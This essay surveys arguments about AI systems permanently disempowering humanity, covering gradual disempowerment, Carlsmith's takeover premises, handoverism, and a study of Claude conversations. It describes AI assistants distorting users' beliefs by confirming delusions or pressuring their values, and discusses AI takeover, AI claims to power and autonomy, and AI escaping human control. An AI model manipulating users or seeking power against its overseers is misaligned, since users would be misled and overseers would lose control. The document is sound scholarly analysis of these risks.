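People might refuse to accept a gradual loss of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) makes this a central criticism of gradual scenarios. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios treat technology as the driving force and people as onlookers. All their feedback loops make matters worse, whereas he expects some to counteract the loss. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The skilled professionals AI now threatens may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

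Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI differently. The European Union has strong labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so neither the EU nor China is likely to adopt AI in the way the United States does. People may also react to what they expect AI to do before it happens. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

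The claim that Kulveit and colleagues allow for no opposing forces is a little unfair, because they discuss checks and balances at length and argue that these could fail. They also think AI-assisted policing could defeat unrest, and that companies and states will have reasons to press on regardless of public feeling. Jedlička grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any upheaval.

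Whether people can resist losing power depends a lot on timing. The writers' strike won rules on AI because studios still needed writers, which is an example of implicit alignment. Strikes are most effective while AI can do only part of the job, but at that stage many people may see no reason to strike. So Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the process will be smooth, but weaker reasons to think that people would win a conflict that began late.

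His point about divergence is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least power. That would be bad for the countries that held back, but they might survive. If a few large ones kept their people in charge and could defend themselves, the outcome would not satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise, which requires the disempowerment of almost all of humanity.

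### Obedient AI and other doubts

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain, but quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

80,000 Hours lists several reasons why someone might not consider the problem pressing, including that advanced AI systems may help people solve it if they avoid the other risks from AI. An honest AI adviser could warn a company that its industry was heading toward an outcome nobody wanted. But a company that held back alone would still lose business, so the advice would help only if it led to agreements that rivals kept. Kulveit and colleagues see some promise here, since their proposed remedies include better tools for bargaining and AI delegates that represent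 people's interests.

Another doubt is whether AI systems that aren't scheming against anyone could cause an existential catastrophe. If each system obeys somebody, it seems that some humans must still be in charge, and the danger would be a small group taking over. Kulveit and colleagues reply that many systems could each follow their instructions and together produce an outcome nobody had chosen. This is possible, but it looks like the weakest step in the argument, because it requires that even the people giving the orders, who would have enormous resources and good advice, can't agree to stop.

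There may also be no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and they expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps. A lack of good solutions would affect whether the problem is worth working on, but it has little to do with whether the problem is real. Finally, someone might deny that this kind of disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but whether the outcome is bad is a separate question from how it could happen.

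### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. Recent official figures are lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the share at 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau later revised this to 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Commerce Department, which uses a different measure, put pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

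The gap between 60% and 52.8% overstates the change. The older figure comes from the Penn World Table, an academic database, and covers the whole economy. The bureau's series covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. But the bureau's series is itself at a record low, so Kulveit and colleagues' description of the share as "remarkably stable" is no longer a good one.

It is much less clear that AI is responsible. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, hours should fall and productivity should jump. In the year to the second quarter, hours worked in these businesses rose by 0.2%, and productivity rose by 2.2%, about the same as its long-run average. Across all businesses, including farms, prices rose by 4.7% while labour costs per unit of output rose by only 1.4%, leaving more for profits and other income that doesn't go to workers. Most of that income still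 goes to human owners and lenders, so a fall in labour's share of income doesn't yet mean that humans as a whole receive a smaller share. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from both labour and capital, which would help distinguish the two.

### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study of what people say to chatbots. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI assistant might wrongly tell them that the forest is scrubland, pressure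 them into caring less about wildlife, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on such a short scale. Because transcripts rarely reveal what people really value, the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's delusion creates a severe potential for distorted beliefs, whether or not the user acts on the delusion.

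Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, and none for value judgements.

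These are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation in isolation. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed. Users also gave conversations with that potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models on these ratings might encourage the problem.

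Even exact rates would be weak evidence about humanity's collective power. Under this definition, a president who commands an army but believes a chatbot's conspiracy theory is situationally disempowered, while a prisoner who sees the situation clearly and acts on their own values is not. The study also has no comparison with what the same people would have believed after talking to friends or watching television. Distorted beliefs could weaken humanity as a whole if they pushed many people in the same direction, or if they hid a loss of power from the people losing it, as Lukes might suspect. But separate conversations can't show whether the errors add up or cancel out, or whether a loss of power is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss as permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring their influence.

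Sharma and colleagues suggest one link between the two kinds of disempowerment. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working without AI. If the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, a growing share of important work could stop reflecting human values.

Low rates aren't very reassuring either, because the gradual scenario doesn't require anyone to be deceived. A translator who loses work to AI may understand what has happened. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct indicators, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of new laws and how far democratic processes still affect outcomes. They don't say what level of any of these indicators would mean that people could no longer recover their influence.

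## Would permanent disempowerment be a catastrophe if people lived well?

Someone could accept that AI will take away humanity's power and still doubt that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that it would be one. He gives the premise a 95% probability, but supports it with little more than a statement that a permanent, unintentional loss of power is very likely to ruin the potential value of the future. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, later assessed the same six premises and gave this one 40%.

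Lowering Carlsmith's premise 6 (that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe) from 95% to 40% reduces his total risk estimate from about 5% to about 2.2%. If the first two premises are set at 100%, lowering premise 6 from 95% to 50% reduces the total from 9.9% to 5.2%.

### What counts as humanity's potential?

In a footnote, Carlsmith discusses two ambiguities in Ord's idea of humanity's long-term potential, one of which is who belongs to humanity. Ord wrote that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. AI systems that took power from humans might then be part of humanity, and its potential might remain intact even if every human died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids this result by assuming that human extinction would end humanity's prospects. It adds that anyone who wants to count successors has to explain what would make them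 a continuation of humanity.

The other ambiguity is which futures count as still open. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and every other future is worth nothing. If people stay in charge, they have a 50% chance of reaching the best one. If AI systems take over, there is a 5% chance that the systems will choose it. If potential means the best future still open, the takeover destroys none of it, because the AI systems could bring that future about if they wanted to. Carlsmith compares this to the sense in which he could jump out of a window, though he won't. If potential means expected value, it falls from 50 to 5, which looks like a catastrophe.

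Expected value causes problems too. If people had only an 8% chance of reaching the best future, the same takeover would lower it to 5%, so a pessimist about humanity has less reason to accept premise 6. Bad news could also count as a catastrophe. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they thought, the expected value of the future might collapse even though nothing had happened. Carlsmith leaves these problems unsolved and asks whether an event drastically reduces the value of the paths that civilisation could "realistically" take. He seems to use that word to exclude good futures that AI systems could choose but never would.

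Kulveit and colleagues use "potential" differently from Carlsmith. They call relative disempowerment in the economy an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. Carlsmith considers losing power a catastrophe if it leads to a much less valuable future, while Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of choice itself a large part of the harm. Evidence that AI systems would rule well therefore counts heavily against Carlsmith's premise but much less against theirs.

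They are less sure about culture. If AI systems made most of the films, books and teaching materials that people enjoyed, they think the outcome would not be obviously bad in itself. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but who have little influence in the states where they live. Few people would say the art makes up for the marginalisation. But that history is so bad partly because it involved conquest, which a peaceful shift to AI would not.

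### Could a future under AI be good?

Carlsmith mentions several reasons for optimism about a future that AI systems control. One is that highly intelligent minds might converge on the same goals because those goals are right. He doubts this, because a program designed to lose at chess would not discover, as it became more intelligent, that it ought to win or to reduce poverty. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, but it concerns only what is possible in principle. Intelligent systems might still tend toward similar goals in practice, as Carlsmith notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers.

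They might also converge because cooperation is useful. Carlsmith finds this harder to assess, but he notes that the incentive to cooperate depends on how powerful the others are. AI systems much more powerful than humans might gain little from being nice to them. Intelligent humans have also committed many atrocities.

The AI systems themselves might also have valuable lives. A civilisation of conscious, happy AIs might be worth a great deal even without people, but one without consciousness might be worth nothing, however prosperous it was. Bostrom described the latter as a "Disneyland with no children". Nobody knows how to tell these two futures apart, so the possibility of valuable AI lives is a weak reason for accepting a takeover, but a fair reason for giving premise 6 a probability below 100%.

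Partial alignment seems to be the most plausible way for people to live well under AI. Carlsmith suggests that developers might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly without stopping it from seeking power in other ways. Such a system might take over and look after everyone, but premise 6 could still be true. In Bales's galaxy example, people flourish on Earth while AI systems decide what happens everywhere else. If those systems filled the galaxy with something worthless, nearly all the value of the future would be lost even though people lived well.

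People also have to survive to live well. If AI systems took power to pursue a goal unrelated to human welfare, extinction might be the most likely form of disempowerment. The systems could use the land and energy that people need, and killing people would stop them from interfering. Systems that didn't depend on human labour would need another reason to keep humans alive. Partial alignment could provide one, but it isn't guaranteed.

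The chance of extinction sets a minimum probability for premise 6. Suppose 70% of the outcomes that satisfy premise 5 end in extinction, and extinction is always a catastrophe. Premise 6 then has a probability of at least 70%, even if AI systems create a wonderful future in every other case. To put it at 50%, a reader has to think either that humans would survive at least half the time or that extinction might not be a catastrophe. The argument is weaker for gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems needn't be pursuing power.

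### People who would hand over power

Some people think humanity should deliberately hand control to an all-powerful AI, a view that has become known as handoverism. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory, who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

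The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of it. Teslo quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Elon Musk's position is less clear. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post from 5 October in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system.) Many readers took this as support for replacing humanity, although the sentence leaves open whether the bootloader survives. Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo also quotes, goes further and treats being displaced and going extinct as something like humanity's purpose.

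It is hard to know how common handoverism is. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. The estimate is fairly weak evidence, because Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects handoverism. Williams thinks Amodei's writing suggests otherwise, whereas Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz complains that the AI companies have no better plan than a handover. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

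Alexander's argument is strong if an AI really would be wiser and kinder than people, because keeping control from it would then mean accepting worse decisions. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Even if someone could, some of Teslo's other objections would remain. It is hard to see what democracy would mean under such a ruler, or when most of humanity would have agreed to its rule. Teslo also finds hardly any explanation of how people would remain useful to one another.

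*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) gives a small example of what might trouble people even under a kind AI. A friend used Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game they had never speedrun, and set a new world record within a couple of days. The record is less of a human achievement than it would once have been, but nobody lost any power, so the example is closer to Markell's worry about involvement than to disempowerment.

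Unlike Alexander's argument, the laboratory worker's compares a handover only with extinction. An outcome can be better than extinction and still be an existential catastrophe, as Ord's category of permanent civilisational collapse shows. The comparison also assumes that nobody can stop superintelligence from being built. If people agreed to a handover only because the builders had left them no other way to survive, their agreement would not be worth much.

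### Power lost and power given away

Carlsmith is concerned about disempowerment that people don't intend. He thinks people may eventually be right to choose to share power with AI systems, especially if those systems are conscious and cooperative, provided that people understand what they are doing. He denies that humans have some deep right to power over the AI systems they build.

To test whether consent makes the difference, we can compare two worlds with the same AI ruler, the same policies and equally happy people. In one, people chose the ruler after years of informed debate. In the other, it took control while they were still debating. The takeover wronged people in the second world, but the two futures may be equally valuable. If a catastrophe is a drastic loss of value, lack of consent can't by itself make a takeover catastrophic. An AI ruler that everybody voted for could still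 cause a catastrophe by wasting the future, because humanity would lose just as much of its potential.

Consent makes more sense as a safeguard. People who have studied an AI system and can still refuse it are less likely to end up with a bad ruler than people who lose control of one by accident. If a system takes power against its designers' intentions, that is also some evidence that its goals are wrong. Treating consent as a safeguard fits Carlsmith's remark that people need time to develop the maturity to choose wisely between futures. On this view, an unintended loss of power is worrying mainly because it is likely to lead to bad outcomes.

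Teslo and Kulveit and colleagues also value self-determination itself, so consent only partly resolves their concern. People who vote for permanent AI rule decide for everyone born later, who can neither agree to the decision nor change it. A temporary arrangement avoids this problem because each generation can end it. In the gradual scenario, every company and voter might agree to their own small step without anyone agreeing to the final result. By Carlsmith's standard, that isn't an informed choice to give up power.

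### What might people owe to AI systems?

Humans might also be wrong to keep all the power. Carlsmith thinks sufficiently sophisticated AI systems may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and may have legitimate claims to political rights and autonomy. He sees alignment as part of the answer, because a system that wants to do what people ask is in a better position than one they have to force to comply.

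*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that standard approaches to reducing existential risk seem to conflict with what a powerful AI agent would need in order to flourish, because they put its goals, its resources and even its judgements of its own worth under human control. The severity of the conflict depends on what well-being consists of. People could in principle control a system tightly and still give it an excellent life if only pleasure mattered, but probably not if flourishing requires setting one's own goals.

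These claims could justify giving AI systems rights or some share of power. They don't show that AI systems are entitled to all of it, and premise 5 requires almost every human to lose power. But they complicate Carlsmith's distinction, because people might refuse to share power that they ought to share. If AI systems then took only the share they were owed, people would have lost that power without choosing to, but the loss would be hard to call a catastrophe.

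### When is a loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI or temporary delegation isn't enough. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every decision, as long as they can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates.

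It is hard to verify that people could never recover their influence, because a society that hasn't recovered by some date might still do so later. Two societies could also have equally little influence today, even if one later recovers and the other never does. The paper therefore separates how much influence people have now from the probability that they will lose it for good.

Suppose a constitution allows people to dismiss an AI government by referendum. If the AI would obey, and people could run the power stations and hospitals without it, they could recover their influence. If nobody still knew how to run them, dismissing the AI might cause a famine, so the right would be of little practical use. In an intermediate case, people could take over, but only because the AI was kind enough to let them. They would have a realistic means of recovery for as long as it stayed kind, though Pettit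 would say it dominated them throughout.

Permanence matters more for humanity's potential than for the people who live under AI rule. If that rule collapsed after 300 years, the disempowerment would not count as permanent, but about ten generations would have lived without a say in their future.

### Disempowerment and loss of control

"Loss of control" often means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. To be in control, people must be able to set and revise goals. They also need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to handle obstacles, and subordinate systems whose goals don't conflict with their own.

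Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it depends on whose control is meant and on the scale of the goals. Under a benevolent AI ruler, people might choose their homes, friends and hobbies, and reliably get what they wanted. They would have a lot of control over their own lives but none over the direction of civilisation, because the ruler would already have settled it.

Loss of control is a much wider category than permanent disempowerment. It can be local and brief, and Chin and colleagues say that the potential for it has existed for a long time. People can lose control through disruption alone, without AI systems gaining it. For example, if faulty software stopped food deliveries for a month, people would lose control of something they cared about. People could also lack direct control over an AI system and still keep control of the things that matter to them.

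### A human dictator with obedient AI

Solving alignment would not remove every threat to people's power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned system pursues the goals of the humans it serves, whatever those goals are, so the people who control it could use it to subjugate everyone else. The paper calls this a misuse catastrophe to distinguish it from a takeover by the AI itself.

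Life under a dictator with an obedient AI army could be as bad for nearly everyone as life under a misaligned AI, because they would have no influence and perhaps no hope of regaining it. Carlsmith's estimate excludes this case because the AI would be doing what its operator intended. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish power held by a small group of humans from power that passes to AI systems, and focus on the second. But a dictatorship that nobody could ever escape would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Describing the danger as humanity's disempowerment can therefore lead people to overlook a case in which one human keeps all the power.

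The table applies the two accounts of disempowerment to five cases. It doesn't say whether each case would be a catastrophe.

| Case | Would Carlsmith count it? | Would Kulveit and colleagues count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes, if misaligned power-seeking caused it | Yes, as the extreme result of losing influence |
| Benevolent AI guardian | Yes, if it took power permanently without people's informed choice | Yes, if people could no longer influence outcomes, even if they had agreed to it |
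| Human dictator using AI | No, if the AI did what the dictator intended | Probably not, because a human would still control outcomes |
| Gradual drift amid prosperity | Only if misaligned power-seeking drove it | Yes, as relative disempowerment |
| Revocable delegation | No, because it isn't permanent | No, if people could take power back in practice |
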